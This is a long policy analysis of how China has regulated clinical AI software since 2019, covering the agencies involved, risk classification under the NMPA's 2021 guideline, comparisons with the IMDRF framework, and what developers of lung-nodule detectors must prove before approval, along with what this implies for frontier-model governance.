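# China's oversight of clinical AI since 2019 and what it shows about the governance of frontier models

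## The agencies, the kinds of rule and the questions to be answered

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses machine learning in patient care, for example to mark suspicious nodules on a chest scan or to suggest a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject. By December 2024 China's device regulator had approved 126 AI products in the highest-risk class of medical device, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, have no single use, and China supervises them through other agencies and rules. The oversight of clinical AI since 2019 is still evidence of how the Chinese state examines AI. How much it shows about the governance of frontier models depends on who holds which powers, and on whether the state leaves a gap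 in oversight because it can't close it or because it chooses not to.

China's general AI policy began with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in 2017 with the aim of global leadership in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the next few years as a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the plan, and officials thought of AI mainly as a set of applications such as face and speech recognition. Medical devices were an exception to the minimal regulation, because the device regulator published its first review criteria for deep-learning software in July 2019, well before the internet regulator wrote any rule on algorithms.

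### Who controls what

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates clinical AI products. *Main Responsibilities of the National Medical Products Administration* (2019) lists registration, standards, the monitoring of adverse events after sale and the investigation of violations. The agency's Center for Medical Device Evaluation (CMDE) conducts technical reviews of domestic high-risk devices and all imported ones, and also organises the technical guidelines for these reviews (NMPA, 2019). Provincial regulators approve domestic medium-risk devices.

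The National Health Commission (NHC), China's health ministry, regulates hospitals and doctors. Its *What we do* (2018) lists the administration of medical institutions and the rules of practice for health professionals among its functions. The NHC does not approve software for sale, but it can tell doctors what a program may and may not do in a consultation.

The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public medical insurance, is responsible for pricing. Provinces typically set the prices of medical services, as China Daily's *Pricing guidelines issued for 28 medical services* (2025) explains, and the administration issues guidelines to reduce the differences between provinces. According to Caixin's *China Fast-Tracks Pricing Approvals for New Medical Technologies* (2026), no medical service reaches large-scale clinical use until the insurance authorities have created a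 billing category and a price for it.

Cities divide responsibility in the same way. The Xiamen government's *各部门主要职责分工*, a table of departmental duties, assigns hospitals, staff and medical technologies to the health department, prices to the insurance department, and the approval of drugs and devices to the market regulator. A company with a new scan-reading program may therefore hold a valid certificate but have no hospital willing to use the program or no way to charge for it.

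The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees online services to the public. It began by controlling online content and, in Singer and Sheehan's account, became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022. Its generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China but, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, exclude internal research and internal use.

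Ethics rules cover research and development. Ten departments issued measures on AI ethics review in spring 2026. According to SESEC's account of them, *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates science policy overall, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies implement and supervise the part that concerns AI.

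A single product can fall under more than one of these remits. A chatbot that discusses symptoms with the public is an online service, so the CAC oversees it. If its maker offers it for diagnosis, it may also be a medical device. If a hospital uses it in consultations, the NHC's rules of practice apply as well.

### How strongly each kind of rule binds

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks legal rules by their force. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, such as the Regulations on the Supervision and Administration of Medical Devices. These regulations rank above the rules of individual ministries.

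Under Article 91, a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, it may not add to the duties of citizens or companies or enlarge the issuing ministry's powers. Where a matter falls to two or more departments, Article 92 calls for a State Council regulation or a joint rule, which helps to explain why so many agencies sign Chinese AI rules. Rules from different ministries have equal rank, each within its own field, so the State Council decides if an NHC rule and an NMPA rule conflict.

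The title of a Chinese regulatory document does not reliably show its legal rank, because ministries use the word "measures" for documents of different standing. A true departmental rule can be identified by an order signed by the head of the department. There is also a large body of notices, opinions and guidelines, which rank below departmental rules and are not among the forms of legislation listed in the Legislation Law.

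For devices, SAMR's *Provisions for Medical Device Registration and Filing* (2021), a departmental rule from the market regulator above the NMPA, requires applicants to "comply" with laws, regulations, rules and mandatory standards, but only to "refer to" technical guidance. Where no mandatory standard exists, it encourages them to adopt recommended ones. A company may formally depart from a guideline, but it would have to persuade the CMDE, which both organises the writing of the guidelines and reviews the application, so the guidance is probably more binding in practice than its legal rank implies.

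China still has no unified national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council has had an AI law in its legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Caixin also reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation.

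### Registration and filing

Device law clearly distinguishes registration from filing. In registration (*zhuce*), the regulator reviews a product's safety, effectiveness and quality management and then decides whether to approve it. In filing (*bei'an*), the maker submits documents and the regulator keeps them for reference. SAMR's provisions require only filing for Class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, and registration for Class II and Class III.

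Outside device law, *bei'an* covers procedures of very different strictness. The lightest simply create a record, as when ministries "file" each new rule with the State Council within 30 days of publishing it. At the CAC, *bei'an* can come close to a licence. Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot fully to the public in September 2023, and *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) describes this as following "a filing application and approval". ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual wait between filing and a place on the register at two to five months. But scholars disagree over whether the system is mere registration or in effect licensing, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains.

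The CAC also runs two filings for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with the provincial office. An application that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter local step, which English reports call "registration", though the Chinese word (*dengji*) differs from the one in device law. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 services that had completed national filing by the end of 2025 and 435 applications with local registration. Filing is therefore the heavier procedure for generative AI and registration the lighter, while for devices the order is reversed. Since the name of a procedure is a poor guide to how strict it is, it is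 more useful to ask whether the authority can refuse and whether the company must wait for its answer.

### The main instruments, 2015–2026

Zhang and colleagues give the dates of the device guidelines. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the sequence of research ethics rules from 2022, and AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) dates the general measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* gives 20 March 2026 as the adoption date of the AI measures, which Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) made public two weeks later. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) covers the pilot scheme, and Yicai Global's *We are still some distance away from the medical scene* (2024) covers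 the radiology guideline. The entry for August 2026 is based on a summary in *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026), from the Beijing office of the Italian trade agency, ITA.

| Date | Instrument | Issuer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2015 | Technical Review Guidelines for the Registration of Medical Device Software | NMPA's predecessor | Technical guideline |
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Policy plan |
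| Jul 2019 | Review Key Points for Deep Learning-Assisted Decision-Making Medical Device Software | NMPA | Technical guideline |
| Jul 2021 | Guidelines for Classification and Definition of AI Medical Software | NMPA | Classification guideline |
| Aug 2021 | Provisions for Medical Device Registration and Filing | SAMR | Departmental rule |
| 2021 | Data Security Law; Personal Information Protection Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Laws |
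| Feb 2022 | Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial) | NHC and another agency | Ministerial document |
| Mar 2022 (in force) | Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation | CAC and others | Departmental rule |
| Mar 2022 | Technical Review Guidelines for AI Medical Devices | NMPA | Technical guideline |
| 2022 | Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics | Party and State Council offices | Policy document |
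| Jan 2023 (in force) | Provisions on Deep Synthesis | CAC and others | Departmental rule |
| Aug 2023 (in force) | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | CAC and six others | Departmental rule |
| Oct 2023 | Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) | Science ministry and others | Ministerial measures |
| Nov 2024 | Price-item guidelines for radiological examinations (Trial) | National Healthcare Security Administration | Pricing guideline |
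| Sep 2025 (in force) | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Content | CAC and others | Ministerial measures |
| Sep 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, revised | Standards bodies under the CAC's guidance | Non-binding framework |
| Nov 2025 | Opinions on "AI + healthcare" | NHC and others | Policy document |
| Jan 2026 (in force) | Cybersecurity Law, amended | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law |
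| Mar 2026 | Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) | MIIT and nine others | Ministerial measures |
| May 2026 | Notice on a pilot for AI ethics review and services | MIIT | Pilot notice |
| Aug 2026 | Guidelines on AI-assisted clinical diagnosis | NHC | Guidelines |

### Models without a stated purpose

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) essentially defines a general-purpose model as one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can write code, translate a contract and discuss a blood test. The profile treats frontier models as a subset of general-purpose models and matches them roughly to what the European Union's AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk.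 Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

Device regulation, by contrast, starts from a single declared purpose. Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026), a legal practice guide, lists the purposes that make a product a medical device in China, including diagnosis, monitoring and treatment, and says the NMPA sets a device's risk class partly by its intended purpose. The declared purpose also determines what the evidence must show, since clinical evaluation must confirm that a device is safe and effective within its stated scope of application.

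This sequence fails at the first step for a general-purpose model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that under European law, a medical purpose would be hard or impossible to prove for a system like ChatGPT, whose maker disclaims medical use and tells users to see a doctor. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) finds the legal status of such models under European device law unclear for the same reason. Chinese device law also relies on intended purpose, so it faces the same difficulty, although its other tests differ.

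Adapting the model for medicine gives the regulator a purpose to assess it against, but device requirements can cover a product's entire development. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025), discussing European and American rules, points out that the developers of the underlying model most likely never followed device requirements when they built it. A medical label also does little to narrow the range of possible uses. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes models that hospitals could fine-tune or prompt for many different tasks, so testing one task leaves the others unexamined.

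*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should govern each use of a general model rather than the model itself, because the uses share no single regulatory objective and rules aimed at the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The argument is persuasive for a misread scan, because a medical regulator already knows what a good reading looks like. It is weaker for dangers that arise from general capability, such as breaking into computer networks, because the user who does the harm will not ask any sector's regulator for approval.

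### What a state can do and what it chooses to do

State capacity is a government's ability to obtain information, judge it expertly, coordinate its agencies and enforce its rules. Each of these abilities leaves evidence that an outsider can look for.

Information means what reaches the regulator. A device applicant must submit test reports and clinical evidence about a particular product. The algorithm registry collects much less detailed information. ChinaTalk found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models shared a single entry, that most version updates never appeared, and that companies' internal use of AI fell outside the system. Expertise is officials' ability to use what they receive. Singer and Sheehan credit the early algorithm rules with giving CAC staff hands-on experience with AI companies, which taught them what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

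Coordination is harder to judge from public documents. Ten departments signed the 2026 ethics measures, which shows that they agreed on a text but not that they share data or act on each other's findings. Enforcement at least has visible results. The recommendation rules led platforms to add a switch that turns off personalised feeds. But the same rules told companies to "actively transmit positive energy", a duty that Singer and Sheehan judge too vague to enforce.

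A long registry is weak evidence of regulatory capacity on its own. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) interprets the registry as a sign that the Chinese government believes it can track and evaluate huge numbers of algorithms. That belief may be correct, but the number of entries measures how many forms officials have processed. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) had already asked the harder question of whether regulators can gain real insight into how an algorithm functions.

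Preference is what a state wants to do with the capacity it has. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders tighten control of technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Their best example is the generative AI rules. The CAC's April 2023 draft required truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity in all training data and outputs, but the final text in July was much milder, after objections from scholars and lobbying by companies. The CAC had not lost any expertise in three months, and the economy was weak, so a changed preference explains a good deal of the shift. But the draft standard was also nearly impossible to meet, and officials may have dropped it partly because of what they had learned about the technology.

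Any missing safeguard is ambiguous in the same way. If no agency tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the state may lack people who can run the test, or it may have them and prefer not to slow its companies down. A failed attempt, such as an order that companies ignored or a review that missed an obvious fault, suggests a lack of capacity. When an agency has the power and staff to act but holds back, the reason is more likely to be preference.

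## How medical AI software is sorted into risk classes

A medical AI product's risk class determines which regulator reviews it and how much its maker has to prove. Article 6 of the State Council's device regulations, last amended in December 2024, describes the three classes by how much control they need: routine management for Class I, strict control for Class II and special measures for Class III.

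Officials apply these descriptions using two general documents. The 2015 Classification Rules set out principles for all devices, and the 2017 Classification Catalogue lists product types with their intended uses and classes. Officials check a product against the catalogue first, according to the NMPA's notes on its 2025 draft revision of the rules. The catalogue's chapter on medical software has 6 main categories and 13 subcategories, according to *基于 IMDRF 视角下的中国医疗器械软件分类的政策建议* (2022), a set of policy proposals from APACMed, an Asia-Pacific association of device makers, and a Chinese chamber of commerce. The chapter covers only standalone software, which runs on an ordinary computer and is not part of a machine such as a scanner.

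In July 2021 the NMPA added a guideline specifically for AI, Announcement No. 47. Its substantive text is only a few paragraphs long, but it sets out the tests for whether an AI program is a medical device and, if so, whether it belongs in Class II or Class III.

### The 2021 guideline as a decision procedure

Under No. 47, a program is a medical device only if it works on medical device data, its core function is to process, measure, model or analyse those data, and it has a medical use. A program that fails any of these conditions falls outside device law, according to APACMed's restatement of the guideline.

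*Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* defines medical device data (医疗器械数据) as "objective data used for medical purposes generated by a medical device" (translation by Mok, 2021). Examples include a CT image and a heart trace from a hospital monitor. In "special circumstances" the term also covers objective data from general-purpose equipment, which could probably include a phone photograph of a mole. It does not cover patient complaints or the conclusions of test and examination reports, such as a radiologist's written conclusion about a CT image.

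A developer can't avoid the definition by adding other data. Under the NMPA's 2019 review points for deep-learning software, a program is "based on" device data whether it uses them alone or with other data. The review points cover registration, not classification, but the NMPA probably reads the phrase the same way in both documents.

A 2017 guideline on mobile devices gives the most useful examples of what counts as a medical purpose. Software for rehabilitation, or for treating obesity or autism, has a medical purpose, while software that records the exercise, weight or habits of healthy people does not. The distinction depends on whether the users are healthy people or patients and on whether the aim is general health or the management of a disease.

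Once a program counts as a device, its class depends on two further tests. One is whether it assists decision-making (辅助决策), which the 2019 review points describe as helping medical staff make clinical decisions by "提供诊疗活动建议" ("providing suggestions for diagnosis and treatment"). The examples in No. 47 are recognising the features of a lesion, judging what kind of lesion it is, guiding medication and drawing up a treatment plan. Software that processes or measures data gives the doctor only "临床参考信息" ("clinical reference information"), so it does not assist decisions in this sense.

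The other test is algorithm maturity. An algorithm has low maturity in a medical use if it is not yet on the market or its safety and effectiveness are not yet fully proven ("未上市或安全有效性尚未得到充分证实"). It has high maturity once both are fully proven.

| | Low maturity | High maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Assists decisions | Class III | Class given by the catalogue and earlier rulings |
| Does not assist decisions | Class II | Class given by the catalogue and earlier rulings |

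Officials soon incorporated the guideline into other work. For example, the Beijing drug regulator's 2023 draft inspection guide also defines an AI medical device by its use of medical device data.

### Four products

The procedure is easiest to follow with actual products, so the table gives the answers for four. The uncertain results need some explanation.

| Product | Device data? | Medical purpose? | Assists decisions? | Result |
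|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung-nodule detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Class III while the algorithm is immature; uncertain afterwards |
| Image-segmentation tool | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Class II while the algorithm is immature; uncertain if it marks lesions |
| Reader of free-text patient complaints | No | Yes | Not relevant | Not a device |
| Hospital scheduling tool | No | No | Not relevant | Not a device |

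InferRead CT Lung, a lung-nodule detector that the NMPA approved in late 2020, appears on a list of certificates from 北京市人民政府, the Beijing city government. It finds nodules of 4 mm or more on chest CT scans and analyses their features. Only trained doctors may use it, and they may not treat its output as the sole basis for a decision. This warning does not lower the class, because No. 47 places any immature software that recognises lesions in Class III, however much the doctor contributes. A sister product that assesses pneumonia has a similar warning and is listed as Class III. It is unclear from No. 47 how long a nodule detector remains immature. Doctors have had such programs for about six years, and the NMPA could eventually decide that the algorithm is proven in this use, in which case the catalogue would determine the class.

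A segmentation tool draws outlines on a scan, for example around the liver. The 2019 review points list segmentation and measurement among the functions that do not assist decisions, so a new tool of this kind should be Class II. The class is uncertain when the tool outlines a suspected tumour, because choosing where to draw the outline comes close to recognising a lesion, which would put the tool in Class III.

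The same algorithm can also face a different level of review depending on whether its maker sells it separately or builds it into a scanner. Official 2023 review points for AI in MRI systems require AI functions that run inside an MRI system to be registered with the whole system, which is Class III. For ultrasound, Cisema, a regulatory consultancy, reports that standalone AI software that streamlines the examination is Class II, while the same sort of function inside a scanner is Class II or III.

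A program that reads a patient's description of chest pain and suggests a heart attack falls outside device law because patient complaints are not medical device data, even though the program has an obvious medical purpose and a mistake could kill someone. The test may appeal to regulators partly because officials can check where data come from more easily than they can judge how dangerous a piece of advice might be. But the origin of the data is a poor measure of risk, and this matters more with the arrival of language models that work mainly on text. The definition also does not clearly settle what happens when a patient types in a reading from a home blood pressure monitor, since the number came from a medical device but reached the program as part of a complaint.

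Scheduling software is not regulated as a medical device because it has no medical purpose and usually handles no device data. APACMed notes that the NMPA's 2022 software guideline also excludes billing and office functions. The exclusion no longer applies if the scheduler reads scans and moves urgent patients up the queue. The pneumonia program on the Beijing list, which helps with this kind of triage for suspected COVID-19 patients, is a Class III device.

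### What the maturity test does

Unlike most risk tests, the maturity test takes account of how much people know about a product as well as how much harm it could do. An algorithm that nobody has yet proved safe goes into the higher class by default if it gives advice, even for a mild disease. For example, new software that grades acne from a clinic's skin-scope images would start in Class III, the same class as software that detects strokes.

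An algorithm counts as mature or immature for a particular medical use. An image-recognition method that has sorted holiday photographs for ten years is still immature when a company first applies it to lung scans. An algorithm already on the market also counts as immature if its safety and effectiveness have not been fully proven. The definition does not specify how many patients, years or trials full proof requires. It is also unclear whether the approval of one company's nodule detector counts towards the maturity of a competitor's, or whether each detector has to build up its own record. A competitor's detector with a similar network but different training data could perform quite differently, so the NMPA has good reason not to count the first approval automatically.

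High maturity moves a product out of the AI guideline and back to the catalogue, which may still put it in Class III. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, list treatment planning, image analysis and diagnostic support among the types of mature software that the catalogue sorts into Class II or III. Surgical planning software, for instance, is Class III except in dentistry and in ear, nose and throat surgery, and how long doctors have used it does not affect its class.

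The NMPA therefore usually has to change the catalogue before experience with a product can lower its class. Its 2021 adjustment procedure allows it to do so as a product's risk changes, taking account of foreign experience and current science. For example, Announcement No. 132, from 30 December 2025, changed the entries for 31 types of device and moved some of them down a class, including small ventilation tubes for the middle ear, which went from Class III to Class II. Makers whose products move from Class III to Class II keep their existing certificates until they expire. To renew, they must apply to the authority responsible for the new class at least six months before the expiry date. None of the 31 changes concerned the chapter on medical software, so more than four years after No. 47, this round did not lower the class of any AI product.

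Products that fit no entry need an individual ruling. A 2017 notice from the NMPA's predecessor allowed companies to apply for one if their product was entirely new to China or differed from existing products in a way that made its class hard to determine. *China's NMPA finalizes rule for novel device classification* (McCarty, 2024) reported that the NMPA finished revising its classification procedure for novel devices in autumn 2024.

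APACMed collected the results of these rulings for software from January 2020 to 21 July 2022. Of 184 products, the classification committee recommended 49 for Class III and 68 for Class II. It considered 62, about a third, not to be medical devices, so device law did not apply to them. It considered another 5 not to be devices in their own right. The figures cover all medical software, not only AI, and include only products whose makers were unsure of the classification and asked for a ruling, so they do not show how typical products are classified. They also count rulings rather than approvals, and the split among approved AI products depends on what developers go on to prove.

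### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a different way of sorting medical software in 2014. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the weight of the software's output in the medical decision. The output may directly treat or diagnose, usually with immediate action to follow. It may drive clinical management, which means that doctors rely on it to plan the next step. Or it may merely inform them, as one piece of information among several. APACMed reproduces the grid, in which category IV carries the highest risk:

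| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The four categories do not correspond to China's three classes, but the logic is comparable. No. 47 reduces the weight of the information to whether the software assists decisions. It leaves out the seriousness of the condition, which China considers mainly through the catalogue, as in the exception for dental surgery. The grid does not consider novelty, so an unproven algorithm and an established one get the same category if they do the same job.

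The two systems differ most on the complaints program. IMDRF defines medical software by its purpose and its independence from device hardware, regardless of where the data comes from. A program that diagnosed heart attacks from a patient's own words would therefore be in category IV, the highest on the grid, but would not be a device in China. The acne program, by contrast, would be in category II at most on the grid, but in Class III in China for as long as its algorithm remained immature. In these two examples, the grid seems to follow the likely harm more closely. The Chinese approach is better suited to cases where regulators don't yet know how well a kind of software works, as was true of much of medical AI in 2021.

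Regulators have adapted the grid in different ways. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority built its 2022 classification on it. In two of the authority's examples, described by APACMed, a program that predicts migraine triggers from diet, sleep and stress falls into Class A, the lowest, while sound therapy for tinnitus falls into Class B because it treats the patient. Australia's regulator may leave some decision-support software entirely unregulated if medical staff use their own judgement alongside it, although it also considers whether the program is a black box or uses AI. China makes no such allowance for human judgement. *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out that regulators generally treat medical AI as an assistant to a doctor, who signs off on the result and bears legal responsibility. China makes this arrangement a condition of use for products like the nodule detector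 but still puts them in the highest class.

### What the industry objects to

APACMed's main complaint is that China's Classification Rules allow standalone software to be only Class II or III, even though the rules describe three levels of risk. The association wants China to adopt the IMDRF approach and move into Class I the three combinations that the grid rates as category I.

The same medical software can be classified differently in different countries. One program helps surgeons measure X-ray images before an operation. It does not plan the operation, but its description matches the entry for surgical planning in China's catalogue, so it is Class III there. It was Class I in Europe. Another program displays a diabetic patient's past glucose readings and gives no treatment advice. According to APACMed, it is Class I in the United States and is not regulated as a device in Japan, South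 Korea or Canada. The US regulator waives review for some of these products.

The association also argues that the catalogue changes too slowly for software. New products have to fit old descriptions, and companies have few chances to discuss difficult cases with the classification committee. One company that made a clip-on sensor for asthma inhalers learned that it should register the sensor together with the drug. But the sensor fitted any inhaler of the same shape, regardless of manufacturer, so there was no single drug to register it with.

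Some of the rules also conflict. The catalogue classifies software that stores and transmits medical images as a device, but the 2022 software guideline defines device functions as measuring, processing, modelling and analysing data, which storage alone does not involve. The US regulator moved such systems from Class III to Class I in 2011 and stopped treating software that only stores, transmits or displays data as a device in 2015. As a result, foreign makers had no proof of approval abroad and could not register the software separately in China.

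The working group behind the criticism and the proposals included staff of Roche, Siemens Healthineers, Baxter and other manufacturers, which would save money if their products moved to a lower class. Class I devices in China need only filing, so products moved to that class would no longer need regulatory review before sale. This seems reasonable for a display of old glucose readings.

Two of APACMed's Class I examples weaken the European comparison because they rest on an older European directive. One is an app that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma. The newer European rule, which APACMed also reproduces, puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions into Class IIa or higher. Europe has thus moved closer to the Chinese position on software that gives medical advice, though it still has a Class I for other software.

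### The 2025 draft of the general rules

The NMPA has been revising the Classification Rules for several years. Its standards centre first consulted the public in October and November 2023, and the agency asked for comments within the regulatory system in August 2024. The public could comment on a further draft from 7 April to 7 May 2025. Most of that draft's changes concern physical products such as wound dressings, implants and gels, and it does not mention AI.

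The draft classifies software as before. A standalone program with a minor effect on medical results would be Class II, one with an important effect would be Class III, and the table still has no Class I entry. The NMPA considered adding criteria for "minor" and "important" but decided against it. It explained that the rules are a framework for all devices, that no precise standard would fit every product, and that officials can consult the catalogue. This reasoning is fair for a document that covers both bandages and brain scanners, but it leaves companies relying on the catalogue, whose slow pace was one of the industry's main complaints.

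Other provisions would keep software out of Class I. Any device with a measuring function, or with the stated purpose of treating a particular disease, would be at least Class II. If a device could fall into two classes, it would be placed in the higher one.

The draft would replace the 2015 rules, but its start date was left blank and its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed. If adopted as written in 2025, it would keep AI software in Class II or III, and No. 47 and the catalogue would still determine which class applies.

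## What a developer must prove before approval

Lung-nodule detectors are a useful example of a Class III application because China has approved more of them than any other kind of AI device. A draft guideline for these programs, *肺结节CT影像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则(征求意见稿)*, bases their Class III status on the catalogue, so they should stay in that class even if their algorithms are later considered mature.

The developer starts by collecting scans from hospitals and paying doctors to label them. It trains an algorithm on some of the scans, tests it on others and then usually runs a clinical trial. The CMDE reviews the results, and inspectors check the company's quality system before the regulator decides.

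### The 2019 review points and the 2022 guideline

The 2019 review points describe deep learning as a "black-box algorithm" that depends on huge amounts of data and computing power. Reviewers can't learn much about such a program from its code, so the criteria focus on how the developer built it and how it performs.

The CMDE considers data quality and whether an algorithm generalises, meaning that it performs well on patients, hospitals and scanners that were not in its training data. The CMDE also considers the clinical risk of each kind of error. A false negative, or missed disease, may delay treatment, which matters most when the disease progresses quickly. A false positive may lead to an unnecessary biopsy or operation. Makers of imported software must also consider whether Chinese patients, disease patterns and medical practice differ from those abroad.

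The review points expressly exclude legal requirements on AI ethics and data ownership from the CMDE's technical review. Developers should still take these requirements into account, and they must submit a statement that their data came from lawful sources. The science ministry has issued separate ethics guidance for research on AI medical imaging.

In March 2022 a longer registration guideline replaced the 2019 review points. It covers AI medical devices in general, whereas the review points were mainly for deep-learning software that assists decisions. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) turns the new guideline into a checklist with seven themes. Most of them, including risk management, data quality and training, were already in the review points.

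The clearest addition is a traceability report, for which the developer must draw up a table linking each requirement for the algorithm to its design, source code, tests and risk controls. A reviewer can then start from a stated risk, such as missing very small nodules, and find the test that addresses it. The checklist also includes stress tests and adversarial tests where they apply. In an adversarial test, the developer makes changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but might mislead the algorithm.

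### Building and labelling the dataset

Under the 2019 review points, scans should come from as many representative hospitals as possible, across regions and levels of the health system, and from a variety of machines and settings. A detector trained only on scans from new machines in Shanghai teaching hospitals might do badly in a county hospital with older equipment. Hospitals remove patients' identities from the scans before transferring them to the company.

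Doctors then mark the nodules. The developer must describe how it selects, trains and tests these doctors, and the tests must measure whether a doctor gives the same answer twice and whether different doctors agree. It must also describe the labelling software, lighting and number of rounds.

Doctors sometimes disagree about whether a faint shadow is a nodule or a blood vessel, so the developer also needs an arbitration procedure, usually with a more experienced doctor making the final decision. Beijing's draft inspection guide bars anyone from doing more than one of three jobs: labelling, reviewing and arbitrating. Without this separation, an arbitrator could confirm their own label.

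郝, 王 and 李 (2023) explain in *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第3部分* that labelling gets so much attention because the labels become the reference standard, so mistakes in them affect both the dataset and the finished product. A program trained on labels that consistently miss one type of nodule will probably miss it too, and a test that uses labels from the same doctors won't reveal the problem.

The developer divides the labelled scans into a training set, a test set and, if needed, a tuning set for adjusting the algorithm's settings. No sample may appear in more than one set. Machine-learning researchers usually call the tuning set a "validation set", but the CMDE renamed it because "validation" has another meaning in device regulation.

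| Set | Purpose | Mix of cases | Artificial variants, such as rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the algorithm | Balanced | Allowed where cases are scarce |
| Tuning | Adjusts its settings | Matches clinical practice | Allowed where cases are scarce |
| Test | Measures its performance | Matches clinical practice | Discouraged; the developer must analyse their effect |

The training set can contain many more rare nodules than a hospital would normally see, so that the algorithm has enough examples to learn from. But the test set must have a realistic mix of cases, because otherwise the results would be misleading about how well the program would work in practice.

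Many developers adapt a network already trained on other images, a method called transfer learning. The 2019 review points require them to summarize how the original developer built the dataset and tested the network. A company that adapts its own imaging network can provide this summary far more easily than one that builds on someone else's general-purpose model.

### Testing the algorithm

The developer measures false negatives and false positives on the test set. It also checks whether the program gives consistent results and still performs well when its input varies. An average can hide a serious weakness, so the developer has to analyse how performance changes with the scanner, its settings, the mix of disease and the features of the lesion. If the program does poorly on one group of patients, the developer may have to restrict its use or add a warning to the instructions.

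Liu and Yu give the example of a program that detects narrowed coronary arteries, made by the company Shukun. Its developers used data from 45 hospitals and reported results by sex, age, region, scanner brand and number of detector rows. A doctor can use these results to see when to be careful with the program's answer, although they don't explain how the network reaches it.

A company may also use a third-party database to validate its software, but only if the database meets strict conditions. An authoritative medical institution must be among its creators, and its cases must come from several hospitals. The database must be closed to developers and much larger than the sample for any single test. Its managers should regularly replace part of the data. A public database fails these conditions because developers may already have seen its cases. The 2019 review points therefore allow companies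 to use one to measure an algorithm's performance, but not to validate the finished software.

Outsiders can see only part of this evidence, because the NMPA has published review summaries for a limited number of products. Liu and Yu applied their checklist to one of these summaries, for a breast-ultrasound program from Yizhun, and found information on six of the seven themes. The summary did not include the traceability analysis. One of the paper's affiliations is a research institute of United Imaging, a large maker of AI devices. Their check shows that the regulator received the main kinds of evidence for this one product, but not how critically the reviewers examined them.

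### Three routes of clinical evaluation

A developer needs a clinical evaluation as well as good results on a test set, because test results don't show how the algorithm performs when doctors use it. The evidence for the evaluation can come from a trial or from other sources. The NMPA's guideline on clinical evaluation calls for a case-by-case judgement because devices differ widely in their technology and in how well doctors already understand them.

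*Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024) describes three routes to approval. A product needs no clinical evaluation if it matches an entry in an official catalogue of exempt devices. Otherwise, the developer may use clinical data to show that the product is equivalent to a similar one already on the market. If neither route is suitable, the developer must run a clinical trial.

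The choice depends on the software's function and novelty as well as its risk class. Under the 2022 guideline, as Han and colleagues explain it, a developer whose software does not assist decisions compares its core functions with those of another product. If the software does assist decisions, the developer compares the core algorithms, and the other product should preferably have had its own trial. New functions, algorithms and uses need a trial. The developer of a second nodule detector could in theory rely on a competitor's trial, but it would have to show that the two algorithms are equivalent, and it is unlikely to know enough about the competitor's network to do so.

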